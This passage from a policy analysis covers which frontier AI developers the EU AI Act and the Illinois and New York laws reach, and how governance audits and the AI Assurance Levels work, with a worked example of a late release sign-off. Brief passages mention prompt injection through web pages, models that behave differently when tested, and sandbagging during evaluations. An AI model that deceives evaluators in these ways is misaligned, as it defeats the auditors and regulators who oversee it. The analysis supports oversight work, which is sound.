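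Regulating the company would also simplify some duties. The state laws require a report on each "substantially modified" model, and what counts as substantial is open to dispute. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have the developer report at regular intervals on any major new capability or dangerous tendency it finds in any of its models. The developer would also report major decisions between those dates, whether it calls the result a new model or an update.

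They answer two objections themselves. The first is that a company could divide its spending among several legal entities to stay under the threshold. They reply that courts and regulators can already treat such entities as one company, using common-control tests like the states' affiliate rule, and that evasion would be conspicuous in an industry with only five to ten leading American firms. That reply works better against shell companies than against creative accounting. A company with a large cloud business would have to decide how much of its chip spending counts as AI research, and that decision could move it above or below the threshold without any new legal entity.

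The second objection is harder to answer. If dangerous capabilities spread to cheaper models, a law aimed at the biggest spenders will not cover them. DeepSeek's R1, which stayed below both compute thresholds, suggests that this can happen quickly. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that regulating large companies may then be inadequate, although they think it will remain necessary. They also admit they have no very good answer for developers behind the frontier. Their case is therefore strongest for duties that concern how a leading company is run, such as governance audits, and weakest for duties meant to keep a particular capability from people who would misuse it.

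The state laws identify a developer by its model and then impose some duties on the organization, which Ball and Ramakrishnan call a sensible intermediate step. But the framework that a developer must write covers its frontier models, and the security requirement mentions only unreleased model weights. An auditor in Illinois would therefore have no clear basis for criticizing a company that protected its weights well but its training algorithms badly.

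### Capability and risk as triggers

For lawmakers worried about models that can help somebody build a weapon, the most direct test is whether a model can do so. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he questioned whether coverage should depend on cost and compute rather than on an evaluation of a system's actual risks.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of threshold. A capability threshold is an ability, such as giving a novice substantial help with a biological weapon, that requires a developer to take additional safety measures. A risk threshold states how much harm, at what probability, is too much. Risk thresholds are more principled because they address the harm itself, but capabilities are easier to evaluate. The paper therefore recommends that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly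 on the capability thresholds for decisions.

A small calculation shows why risk is so hard to use as a legal line. Suppose an assessor expects 20 people a year to attempt a biological attack with a model's help, and estimates that the help raises each person's chance of success by half a percentage point. The model then adds

20 × 0.005 = 0.1

expected attacks a year. If each of the two inputs could be three times too high or three times too low, the result could be anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.9. With a legal threshold of 0.05, two competent assessors could reach opposite conclusions about whether the law applied.

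Capability thresholds avoid some of this uncertainty, but Koessler and her co-authors propose them for decisions about developing and releasing a model, which a company makes after testing it. If a law used them to decide which developers it covers, every developer that might be near the threshold would have to run dangerous-capability tests to find out whether the law required it to run them. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends compute thresholds on this point, as the best available way to reduce the burden of regulation.

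A capability trigger also gives developers a reason to learn less about their models. A model's score depends on how hard the testers try, including which tools they provide and how many attempts they allow. A developer that wanted to avoid coverage could test briefly, use plain prompts and stop while the score was still low. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that such a trigger would discourage developers from investigating and disclosing dangerous properties at a time when the public relies on developers for that information. They would consider a trigger for models that clearly exhibit highly dangerous capabilities, but only with caution.

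The EU's rule reverses this incentive, because a provider above the compute threshold that has tested little cannot rebut the presumption of systemic risk and stays covered. The state laws use capability later, in the safety frameworks of developers that are already covered. Both approaches apply capability tests only to developers that already exceed a compute threshold, which seems the best use of the tests while their results depend so much on the effort put into them.

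### Designation by the European Commission

Under Articles 51 and 52 of the AI Act, the European Commission may also designate a general-purpose model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises the Commission. This power has been in force since August 2025.

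Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria that the Commission must take into account:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the training compute, or substitutes such as the cost, duration or energy use of training;
- the kinds of input and output, for example text, images or biological sequences;
- benchmarks and evaluations of capability, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use;
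- its impact on the EU market through its reach, which the Act presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access;
- the number of registered end users.

The Act assigns no weights to the criteria and sets no minimum score. A distilled model trained with 3 × 10^24 operations could qualify based on its benchmark results and business customers, even though its training compute is less than a third of the threshold. The presumption about 10,000 business users establishes only that the model has high market impact, and the Commission would still have to make the overall judgment.

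A provider can ask the Commission to reassess a designation, but only with objective, detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision. It must wait at least six months after the designation before asking, and another six before asking again if the Commission maintains the designation. A provider that thinks the decision was wrong from the start can challenge it before the EU's General Court.

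Designation catches unexpected cases that a fixed threshold misses, but makes coverage less predictable. The Institute for Law & AI names three obstacles to regulators updating the scope of such laws: companies fear sudden changes, legislators fear agency overreach, and agencies may lack capacity. All three apply to designation. The Commission also has to notice a model before designating it, and providers below the compute threshold have no duty to notify the Commission.

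The American states have been less willing to give officials this kind of discretion. An earlier version of SB 53 let California's Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but lawmakers removed that power. The Department of Technology now only advises the legislature on the definition. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the department must consider similar thresholds in international standards and federal rules, and consult academics, industry and the open-source community. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe the choice of which companies to cover as one of the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risk for years.

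### The number of users

The last two criteria in Annex XIII concern reach, which the EU's Digital Services Act uses as its main test. That law covers very large online platforms, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the Union, about a tenth of its population. Reach is a sensible test for platforms because they can do more harm as their audiences grow.

Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a similar risk from AI. If hundreds of millions of people and businesses depend on one system, an attacker could disrupt many of them at once by hiding instructions in web pages that the system reads, even if the model has no catastrophic abilities. A threshold based on the number of users would identify such systems.

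A threshold based on user numbers would do little about weapons risks, where one user may be enough to cause harm, and nothing about a model that only its developer uses. A developer also learns its user numbers only after release, too late to trigger a duty to test beforehand. With an open-weight model, it may never learn them, because people can copy the files and run them on their own machines. User numbers are therefore a better trigger for monitoring duties than for safety checks before release.

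### How the tests combine

Much depends on whether a law joins its tests with "and" or with "or". Suppose 12 developers have trained a model above 10^26 operations, nine spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research, and seven do both. A law that requires both tests covers seven developers. A law that requires either one covers

12 + 9 − 7 = 14.

If a law covers only developers that exceed both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold, a developer can avoid it by staying below either one. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* reports a concern that companies might keep a model just under the compute threshold or structure their operations to avoid the revenue threshold. If exceeding either threshold is enough, a developer must stay below both to avoid the law, but an error in either measure can bring in a company that nobody meant to regulate.

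Critics of SB 1047 objected that falling prices would eventually bring ordinary models above its threshold of 10^26 operations, so an amendment also required the training compute to cost at least $100 million. The state laws now similarly impose their heavier duties only on developers that meet both a compute and a revenue threshold. If revenue alone were enough, the laws would cover large companies in unrelated industries, such as supermarket chains. The EU covers models that either pass its compute threshold or are designated by the Commission.

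A state could close the gap for rich start-ups by requiring training compute above 10^26 operations and either $500 million in revenue or $500 million in AI research spending. The heavier duties would then apply to a laboratory that spends billions of its investors' money, but normally not to a university that once trained a large model.

### Four developers under three laws

The table applies the rules to four invented developers, all of which operate in the EU, Illinois and New York. The EU rules are in force, while both state laws have been enacted but do not yet apply.

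| Developer | EU AI Act | Illinois SB 315 | New York RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Large laboratory.** Revenue of $8 billion; sells a model trained with 4 × 10^26 operations | Presumed systemic risk; full duties | Large frontier developer; all duties, including the yearly audit | Large frontier developer; all duties, but the act requires no audit |
| **Rich start-up.** $3 billion from investors, no revenue; releases a free model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations | Presumed systemic risk; full duties | Frontier developer; short transparency reports, incident reports and whistleblower protection | Frontier developer; short transparency reports and incident reports |
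| **Fine-tuner.** Revenue of $2 billion; spends 10^23 operations adapting another company's open model, trained with 2 × 10^26 | Does not become the provider of the model | Probably not a frontier developer | Not a frontier developer |
| **Internal user.** Investment firm with revenue of $900 million; trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and uses it only in its own offices | Unsettled | Large frontier developer; framework, audit, summaries of internal-use risk and incident reports | Large frontier developer; as in Illinois, but without the audit |

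The rules differ most for the start-up. The EU treats it like the large laboratory because the classification does not depend on revenue, while both states require little more from it than basic facts and incident reports.

New York's wording is clearer than Illinois's for the fine-tuner. It defines a frontier developer as a person who has personally used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold, and this company has used a thousandth of that amount. Davis Wright Tremaine likewise reads the New York act as excluding companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models. The fine-tuner's 10^23 operations are also far below the EU's one-third threshold for modifiers.

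The investment firm never makes its model available to outsiders, so it owes no transparency report in Illinois or New York. The other duties still apply, because both states define developers by what they train. Davis Wright Tremaine describes New York's law as applying to developers who make their models available in the state, but the statute also covers models developed or operating there, which includes this one. The AI Act's duties generally apply when a developer places a model on the EU market, which the firm has not done. However, Recital 97, in the Act's explanatory preamble, suggests that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. Recitals help courts interpret a law but create no duties themselves, so the firm could not be sure of its position until the Commission or a court addressed the point.

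## What a governance audit examines and how it proceeds

Illinois would require two of the four hypothetical developers just described, the large laboratory and the investment firm, to hire an auditor. The duty comes from section 10(d) of SB 315, which the state has enacted but does not apply until January 1, 2028. The section's wording will largely determine what the first compulsory audits of frontier developers cover.

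### The Illinois audit clause

The Illinois General Assembly requires a large frontier developer to hire a third party every year for "an independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this Section". The audit covers the duties in section 10 on safety frameworks, transparency reports and summaries of internal-use risk, and the section's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework.

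The audit does not cover the duty to report critical safety incidents or the protection of whistleblowers, because those are in sections 15 and 20. It can still cover some incident handling, because the framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to incidents. If the developer promises in its framework that engineers will escalate a suspected incident within four hours, the auditor can check whether they did. The audit does not cover whether the developer then reported the incident to the state within 72 hours, unless the framework repeats that deadline.

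Law firms describe the audit's scope differently. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describe an audit of compliance with the whole act. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* limits it to the framework requirements, which is closer to the text. But the clause on equivalent federal rules supports the broader reading, because it requires those rules to include audits of "critical safety incident reporting". The legislators may have believed that their own audit covered incidents. A cautious developer would ask its auditor to check the incident reports as well.

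The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe and explain any material deviations, including the rationale for them, and give any recommendations for better compliance. It must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the company has put senior people in charge of implementation and given them the power to do the job. The auditor must set out the method, the kind of information reviewed, the people involved and any conflicts of interest. The lead auditor signs to certify the results, and the developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

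The act does not define "substantially" or "material". It also sets no period for the audit to cover and no deadline for the auditor's report, so a developer that hires its first auditor in December 2028 might publish nothing until well into 2029.

### From scope to follow-up

The steps of such an audit are familiar from other industries. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes how they could apply to AI developers. The paper covers voluntary checks and calls them "reviews", since "audit" usually suggests a more formal process and a legal obligation, but much of its guidance also fits the Illinois audit.

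The auditor and the developer first agree on which duties, models and period the audit will cover. A narrow scope can produce a finding that is correct but misleading. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes four ways this happens. The auditor may examine the flagship product while an internal research model with wider permissions poses the greater risk. The company may loosen a filter or add a tool after the auditor has tested the system. Components that are safe separately may be dangerous when combined. And a company may protect its public interface well but leave the servers that store its model weights exposed.

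A complete inventory of models, including unreleased ones, helps with the first problem. The auditor can compare it with records of how the company used its chips, and ask about any large block of computing time not accounted for by the listed models. The audit's scope also needs to be flexible, because some important questions come up only after the audit begins.

| Subject | What the auditor tries to find out | Useful evidence | Covered by the Illinois audit? |
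|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments | Did the developer test each model against its thresholds and report the results fairly? | Test plans, raw scores, repeat runs of some tests | Yes |
| Release decisions | Did someone with authority review the risks and safeguards first? | Minutes, signatures, deployment logs | Yes |
| Security of model weights | Who can open or copy the files? | Access lists, logs, results of attempted break-ins by hired testers | Yes, for unreleased weights |
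| Incident response | Do staff recognize and escalate incidents as the procedure requires? | Tickets, message threads, drills | The framework's procedure, but not the duty to report to the state |
| Internal use | Has the company assessed the models that only its staff use? | Model inventory, compute records, summaries sent to the state | Yes |
| Staff authority | Can the people responsible for safety delay a release? | Job descriptions, records of past disputes, interviews | Yes |
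| Channels for concerns | Can employees report a danger safely and get an answer? | Anonymous surveys, case files | Only if the framework promises such channels |

Next, the auditor needs criteria, which are the statements to judge the company against. Many sentences in a safety framework are too general to check directly. Homewood and colleagues give the example of a developer that wants its safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, to stay accurate after release. This objective can be broken into controls that an auditor can mark yes or no, such as whether two named employees monitor the safety case, whether the company reviews its assumptions about attackers every quarter, and whether the team meets after each release.

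Writing controls takes time and money, and rigid ones can make it harder for a company to respond to new risks. Grading the framework's own sentences is cheaper and easy for outsiders to follow, but it leaves more to the auditor's interpretation. A third option is to grade each process on a maturity scale, from improvised to continuously improving. Homewood and colleagues think this probably goes beyond a compliance review, because the company has to define several levels of performance when compliance needs only one.

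When the developer or a firm it hires writes the controls before the review, the developer has considerable influence over its own test. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore recommends that auditors remain free to choose their own metrics and criteria for success.

The auditor then collects evidence, which Homewood and colleagues sort into four tiers: structural, procedural, operational and technical. Structural evidence, such as an organization chart, may show that the company has a safety officer. Procedural evidence, such as an approval email, may show that someone asked her to approve a release. Operational evidence, such as an interview with her, may reveal that she heard about the launch only the evening before. Technical evidence, such as the deployment log, shows the minute the model went live. An auditor who saw only the chart and the email would probably conclude that the approval process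 worked.

Interviews are valuable because much of what happens in a company is never written down, but employees may hold back. Homewood and colleagues cite fear of retaliation, the belief that speaking up changes nothing, and pay that depends on the company's success as reasons. At an AI developer, employees with shares may lose money if an audit delays a launch. Auditors can reduce this problem by interviewing employees privately, surveying them anonymously, and comparing what they say with the logs.

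The auditor then tests the company's controls, checking first whether each control would prevent the failure it targets if everyone followed it, and then whether it worked throughout the audit period. To test a rule that departing employees lose access to model weights on their last day, the auditor might take 25 people who left during the year and compare their departure dates with the dates their accounts were closed. The auditor might test incident response by watching a drill, and risk assessments by repeating some of the company's evaluations and comparing the scores.

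A useful finding covers what the rule required, what happened, why it happened and what harm could result. The developer should see a draft so that it can correct factual errors and supply missing evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends documenting the developer's responses and, where appropriate, including them in the final record along with how the auditor dealt with them. This makes it harder for the developer to negotiate a softer conclusion in private. If the developer refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an adverse inference, as established auditing standards provide.

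The final report should also list what the auditor left out and why. Illinois requires the report to describe the audit method but doesn't explicitly require a list of exclusions. The act also doesn't require the developer to carry out the auditor's recommendations, or the next year's auditor to check whether it has. Auditors in other fields normally begin with the previous year's findings, and auditors of AI developers should do the same.

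### A worked example: twelve releases

Suppose the large laboratory's framework contains this sentence: "Before the company releases a frontier model, the chief safety officer reviews the risk assessment and the adequacy of the mitigations, and signs the review." An Illinois framework must cover reviews of this kind. Suppose also that the company releases twelve new or substantially modified models in 2028.

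The auditor first checks that there were twelve releases by comparing the company's list with the transparency reports on its website, the deployment log and the models available to customers. A release missing from the list would probably worry her more than a late signature.

Twelve is a small enough number to examine them all. If she picked four at random and only one of the twelve was late, her chance of missing it would be

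(11/12) × (10/11) × (9/10) × (8/9) = 8/12,

or about 67%.

For each release, the auditor notes when the officer signed the review and when the first customer could use the model. She takes the signing time from the document system's timestamp instead of the date typed on the form, and checks that the officer had the test results before he signed. Eleven of the signatures came before the release, but the seventh model went live on Tuesday, May 9, and the officer didn't sign until Thursday, May 11.

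The signature could be two days late for at least two reasons. In the first case, the officer held a review meeting on Monday, and the minutes record the test results, a discussion of one filter and his approval. He then left on a trip and signed the form when he got back. In the second, there was no meeting. The sales team had promised the model to a customer for Tuesday, and the officer first opened the risk assessment on Wednesday. The auditor needs minutes, calendars, messages and interviews to tell these cases apart.

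She then decides whether the deviation is material. Financial auditors treat an error as material if it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of people who rely on the accounts. By analogy, the lapse is material if it would change how the state or the public judges the company's management of catastrophic risk. She can't decide this from the compliance rate of 11 out of 12 (92%) alone, because missing one review of a dangerous model can matter more than missing several reviews of minor updates. She considers what the model could do, how many people could use it during those two days, whether the review led to new safeguards, and whether the company itself noticed the lapse.

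If the review took place on Monday, the finding might read:

> The framework requires a signed review of mitigations before each release. The chief safety officer reviewed the mitigations before all twelve releases. For release 7, he approved them on May 8 but signed the record on May 11, two days after release, because he was travelling. The deviation is not material. The developer should authorize a deputy to sign in his absence.

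If nobody reviewed the model until Wednesday, and its test results had crossed the company's threshold for biological weapons, the finding would be very different:

> The model in release 7 had crossed the developer's threshold for biological weapons. The developer made it available to customers on May 9, a day before the responsible officer began to review the mitigations. The deviation is material, and the release team cited a customer deadline as the reason.

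Despite the second finding, the auditor could still report that the developer substantially complied except in the case of release 7, because the act asks for an overall conclusion and for the material deviations separately. Financial auditors similarly give a qualified opinion when a problem is material but limited, and an adverse opinion when it affects the accounts as a whole.

The act requires a description of "material deviations" but an explanation of "any deviation", which suggests that a careful auditor would mention the late signature in the report even if it was harmless.

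In both versions, the company's software allowed a release without a signature, which is a weakness in its controls. The eleven on-time reviews show that people were diligent, but not that anything would have stopped a release if they hadn't been. The auditor could confirm the weakness by asking an engineer to try an unsigned release in a test environment. Her assessment of internal controls may therefore be harsher than her conclusion on compliance, and her most useful recommendation would be to make the software block unsigned releases.

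### Design choices for a compliance review

In May 2025, when Homewood and colleagues published their proposal, twelve companies had safety frameworks. Two of them, Anthropic and the Abu Dhabi technology company G42, had committed to outside reviews of whether they followed their frameworks. Such reviews also help directors and employees on other projects, who often can't see whether colleagues are keeping the company's promises. Research in other fields suggests that people perform better when they expect an audit, though nobody has shown this for AI developers.

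The proposal covers six choices and offers three levels of ambition for each. The Illinois act settles some of these choices and leaves others to the developer and its auditor.

| Choice | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive | Illinois act, from 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A Big Four accounting firm | The same, with an AI evaluation firm | The same, with experts in several fields | An independent and competent third party |
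| Evidence | Structural | Structural and procedural, plus staff interviews | All four tiers | All materials reasonably necessary |
| Assessment | Grade the framework as written | A few controls | Detailed controls | Not specified |
| Disclosure | The fact that a review took place | Overall result in public; summary to selected outsiders | Summary in public; details to selected outsiders | Summary and redacted report in public |
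| Response to failures | No delay | Delay some actions until a few key areas comply | The same, for more key areas | No delay required |
| Timing | When the company chooses | Every year | Every year | Every year |

Illinois comes close to or exceeds the comprehensive option on evidence and disclosure. Its main omission is that it does not link the audit to the company's later decisions. Homewood and colleagues suggest that a company specify in advance which releases or training runs it will postpone if a reviewer finds problems in certain areas. In Illinois, a developer whose report identifies a material deviation can release its next model the same day.

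The yearly schedule makes this more important. In the worked example, the public might learn about the May release only in early 2029, when the model could already be obsolete. Staff may also behave more carefully when they know the auditor is coming. Reviews tied to releases would encourage that care when it matters most, but they could delay launches, and companies would probably resist them. For a developer with many releases, it seems best to combine a yearly audit of the whole organization with a short check of the release procedure before the riskiest models go out.

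### The problem of a weak framework

A developer can fully comply with a framework that does little for safety. Suppose one company promises to "consider" testing for biological risks and to add safeguards "as appropriate". Another promises that outside specialists will try to break its safeguards for six weeks before release, but stops them after five to meet a launch date. An auditor would find full compliance at the first company and a deviation at the second, even though the second did far more. A reader comparing the two reports could wrongly conclude that the first company was safer.

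*Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that vague commitments cannot be meaningfully audited, and quotes a promise that a laboratory "may also solicit external expert input". Homewood and colleagues criticize the same wording, which they take from Anthropic's policy at the time. They recommend replacing optional clauses with conditional ones that specify when the company must consult experts. They also want reviewers to list the commitments that are too vague to check. Such a list would embarrass a developer but would not force it to write clearer commitments.

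Governance audits can be procedural or substantive. A procedural audit checks whether the safety officer reviewed the mitigations before release, while a substantive audit checks whether the mitigations were good enough. Homewood and colleagues make the same distinction between compliance reviews and adequacy reviews. Two competent auditors with the same records will usually agree on the procedural question but may well disagree on the substantive one, because it depends on how much risk is acceptable and on tests whose reliability is still disputed.

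The Illinois audit is mainly procedural but has substantive elements. If a developer publicly claims that its safeguards reliably prevent its models from helping with weapons, an auditor checking compliance with the ban on misleading statements needs to know whether the claim is true, or at least whether the company had reasonable grounds for it. Assessing internal controls also requires judgment. Latham & Watkins expects auditors to look for measures such as a chief AI safety officer, board oversight and documented escalation procedures. A company could have all of these and still ignore its safety officer's objections to launches, so the statute's reference to the "empowerment" of senior staff matters.

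However, the act asks for recommendations only on the developer's "policies and processes for ensuring compliance". An auditor who thinks a framework is inadequate, even though the company follows it, has no obvious place to say so in the required report.

One solution is for the state to set minimum standards. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights urges other states to define what counts as an adequate framework. A minimum standard could require a procedure, such as having an outside team test the safeguards of any model above a certain capability threshold before it goes on sale. It could also require a result, such as safeguards that withstand 200 hours of attack by specialists. A procedure is easier to audit, but a company can satisfy the requirement with a poor test. A result is closer to what the public cares about, but the right number may change within months, and developers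 will learn to prepare for the specific test. A legislature would have trouble keeping either kind of standard up to date, so an agency would need the power to revise them.

The other solution is to let auditors judge adequacy. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that they assess a company against industry best practice as well as its own policies and the law. As a small precedent, the evaluation organization METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and *Frontier AI Auditing* counts this review among the first audits at the lowest of its proposed assurance levels. But a general power to judge adequacy would let a private firm chosen and paid by the developer decide how much catastrophic risk other people should bear. Without agreed criteria, a developer could also look for an auditor with low expectations.

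The two solutions work better together, because an auditor can criticize a weak framework with more authority if the state has set a minimum. Until it does, the most defensible arrangement is for the auditor to issue a signed opinion on compliance and, separately, a reasoned assessment of adequacy that readers can dispute. The procedural audit is still worth having, because companies under pressure to launch may break even modest promises. Such an audit would have uncovered the material finding in the worked example without anyone deciding how safe the model ought to be.

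### What "generally accepted auditing standards" can mean

The Illinois act borrows the phrase "generally accepted auditing standards", which American accountants use for the rules on auditing financial statements. Taken literally, those rules don't fit a review of safety procedures. The technology trade group Chamber of Progress called the audit requirements "all liability and no standards", according to Gadget Review's *America's Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois*. CPA Practice Advisor's *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* argues that the statute also leaves open who will perform the audits.

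The trade group's criticism is partly right. Auditing standards cover how to plan the work, how much evidence to gather, what to document and how to report. The auditor also needs criteria for what the company should have done. In a financial audit, the accounting rules supply those criteria, but no equivalent rules exist for AI.

Governance audits can follow existing standards with only modest adaptation. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants has attestation standards for subjects other than financial statements, including compliance with laws, and accountants elsewhere use an international standard called ISAE 3000. Technology companies already commission SOC 2 reports, in which accountants examine their security controls under the American standards. Latham & Watkins suggests that developers consider firms with SOC 2 or cybersecurity experience as auditors. AEF-1, a voluntary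 standard for AI evaluation, covers matters such as an evaluator's independence, freedom to choose methods and the disclosure of conflicts of interest.

Criteria are much harder to find. *Frontier AI Auditing* reported in January 2026 that no set of criteria for frontier AI systems was universally accepted or sufficiently detailed. There is no agreement on how long testers should attack a safeguard before an auditor accepts that it works, or on how large a change in capability should trigger a new assessment. Financial auditors often start with a rule of thumb for materiality, such as 5% of profit before tax. AI auditors have no such rule and must argue each case, as in the example of the late signature.

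In Illinois, the statute and the developer's own framework fill this gap. The first auditors will probably follow an attestation standard, turn the framework into a list of controls and bring in AI specialists for the technical parts. Auditors must disclose their method, so readers will at least see which standard they used. But two auditors could reasonably choose different standards, which would make their reports hard to compare.

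The complaint about liability also has some merit. The act sets a civil penalty for developers that fail to have the required audit, but none for auditors. If the Attorney General decided that an auditor's methods fell short of accepted standards, the developer could have to pay, even though nobody had told it in advance which standards would be sufficient. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights suggests that the state's emergency management agency issue non-binding guidance on what makes an audit adequate. If the agency published this guidance before 2028, developers could write the standards into their contracts with auditors.

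## What auditors can see and how much assurance they give

Auditing standards set how much evidence an auditor should gather, but the developer holds nearly all of it. In the example of the twelve releases, the auditor found the late signature because she could read the document system's timestamps and the deployment log. If she had seen only the signed forms and their typed dates, she might have reported that all twelve reviews were on time. Readers therefore need to know what the auditor saw to judge how far to trust an audit.

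### Kinds of access

Anyone can read a developer's public documents, such as its safety framework and transparency reports, and check whether the framework covers all ten topics that Illinois lists or whether two published claims contradict each other. But these documents can't establish that the company did what it describes. *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that public information rarely reveals the exact conditions of a test or whether the company softened or withheld bad results.

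An auditor with black-box access can send requests to the model through its ordinary interface and read the answers. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least this level of access, because it gives concrete evidence about the particular system. Black-box testing works whatever the model's internal design, is easy to repeat, and exposes fewer of the developer's secrets than deeper access does.

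Black-box tests are much better at finding failures than at ruling them out. A single set of working instructions for a nerve agent proves that the safeguards can fail. But suppose an auditor sends 3,000 dangerous requests and the model refuses them all. If it failed once in every 1,000 such requests, her chance of seeing no failure would be

0.999^3000 ≈ 5%,

so she can be fairly confident that the true rate is lower. At a rate just below one in 1,000, a million such requests would still produce nearly 1,000 dangerous answers. The calculation also covers only requests like hers, and an attacker will look for other kinds.

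*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* also claims that black-box results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice. That claim is too strong for the newest models. The developer may give customers a different version or different filters from those the auditors tested, and a model may behave differently when it detects a test. It may even underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

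Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors need more than access to a model's interface. With white-box access, meaning access to the weights and internal computations, an auditor can calculate, rather than guess, which changes to a request push the model towards a forbidden answer. The auditor can also fine-tune a copy on a few examples. If a model that refused to discuss a virus then gives expert advice, the model already contained that knowledge and the refusal was only a safeguard. Gray-box access gives an auditor only some of the internals.

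The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, since the first treats black-box access as a minimum and discusses when auditors need more. How much access they need depends on the claim they are checking. Black-box access can support a claim that a model usually refuses a certain kind of request, but auditors need to study the model's internals to support a claim that it lacks a dangerous ability. Even that work has limits, because researchers cannot yet reliably identify a model's knowledge or aims from its weights.

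To find out who approved a model's release, an auditor needs minutes, incident tickets, records of chip use and conversations with staff, because even full access to the model would not show this. She can learn little from these sources about what the model can do, and the company may have kept poor records.

All of this evidence goes out of date, so *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends examining slow-changing matters such as governance once or twice a year, reviewing major releases and serious incidents as they happen, and monitoring model behavior and settings automatically. Auditors should specify the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding should expire when those conditions no longer apply. Continuous access makes this possible, but only for the systems the auditor monitors.

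### The four AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing*, whose lead author is Miles Brundage of the research institute AVERI, defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Each level indicates how much confidence an audit's findings deserve, based on the auditors' access, time and methods.

At AAL-1, which gives limited assurance, the auditor examines one system, mainly through its interface. She can query several versions, read the model's written reasoning and switch off the filters that block dangerous requests. She runs her own tests for dangerous capabilities, makes a limited attempt to break the safeguards and interviews a few key people about who reports to whom. She takes on trust most of what the company says about itself, including how it trained the model. If the large laboratory in the earlier example told her that its safety officer reviews every release, she would probably have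 to accept that.

AAL-2, moderate assurance, adds gray-box access to the key systems, samples of training and test logs, decision records, information on past incidents, and interviews across several departments. The auditor repeats some of the company's evaluations, looks for sandbagging, and checks statistically that the model she tested is the one customers use. She still assumes that her samples are representative and that the company isn't deliberately deceiving her. She would find the late signature if release 7 were in her sample.

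At AAL-3 (high assurance), the auditor has white-box access to every model and may examine any system, process or decision. She sees internal messages about safety and reviews major decisions as the company makes them, so she could learn on the day release 7 went live that it lacked a signature. She relies on the monitoring equipment working properly and on at least one of the auditors involved being honest and competent.

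At AAL-4, very high assurance, auditors start from the possibility that the company is cheating. Several independent teams would inspect sites at short notice, use logs that reveal tampering and take sample chips apart to look for hidden changes. They would require proof that even the timestamp on the signature had not been altered. The main things they would still take on trust are that nobody has invented an unknown method of evasion or found a flaw in well-studied cryptography. The proposed level is meant for uses such as verifying a safety agreement between the United States and China.

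| Level | Duration | Rough cost | Feasibility, as estimated in January 2026 | Recommended for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already feasible | All frontier AI, as a minimum |
| AAL-2 | Months at least | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment | The most advanced developers, as a near-term goal |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027, with investment | No developer yet |
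| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027, with investment | No developer yet |

For example, the most advanced developers could be those that in the past year produced a system at most three months behind the state of the art.

The Illinois law, whose audit duty starts only in 2028, does not specify an assurance level. The internal controls assessment it requires suggests AAL-2, because an auditor can hardly judge from an organization chart whether senior staff have real authority. However, the law grants access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit. "Materials" fits documents and logs better than interviews or time with an unreleased model, so a developer could dispute access to either of the latter. Auditors would do well to settle both points in the contract.

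### Blind spots, costs and technical limits

An audit that lasts only a few weeks can't verify some claims. The auditor may report that she found no evidence that the model helps with new kinds of cyberattack, but users with months to spare may draw out an ability she missed. She also can't confirm that the company has no undisclosed training runs. The wording of her conclusion therefore matters, because the company can easily turn "we found no evidence in three weeks" into "auditors confirmed the model is safe" in a press release.

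The cost estimates are very uncertain, but money is unlikely to be the main obstacle for companies that the Illinois audit duty covers. Even a $5 million program would cost a developer at the $500 million revenue threshold 1% of its revenue. The company also has to spare engineers to answer auditors' questions, and few people can do the technical work of an audit.

The highest levels face a technical obstacle as well. To rule out a secret training run, auditors have to account for how the company used its chips, and small gaps matter. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days at half their peak speed. They perform about 3.8 × 10^26 operations. If the auditor can't explain 3% of that, the gap is

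0.03 × 3.8 × 10^26 ≈ 1.1 × 10^25,

enough to train a model above the EU's threshold. A company's own usage reports can't close the gap if the company might falsify them, which is why AAL-4 calls for tamper-evident logs and checks on the hardware itself.

Auditors also need ways to test a model without being able to steal it and without letting the developer see the tests. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this with software called PySyft, using protected areas on Nvidia chips, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* called AAL-3 at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. Its forecast dates for both depended on significant investment, so a legislature shouldn't treat them as a timetable.

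### Six days inside OpenAI

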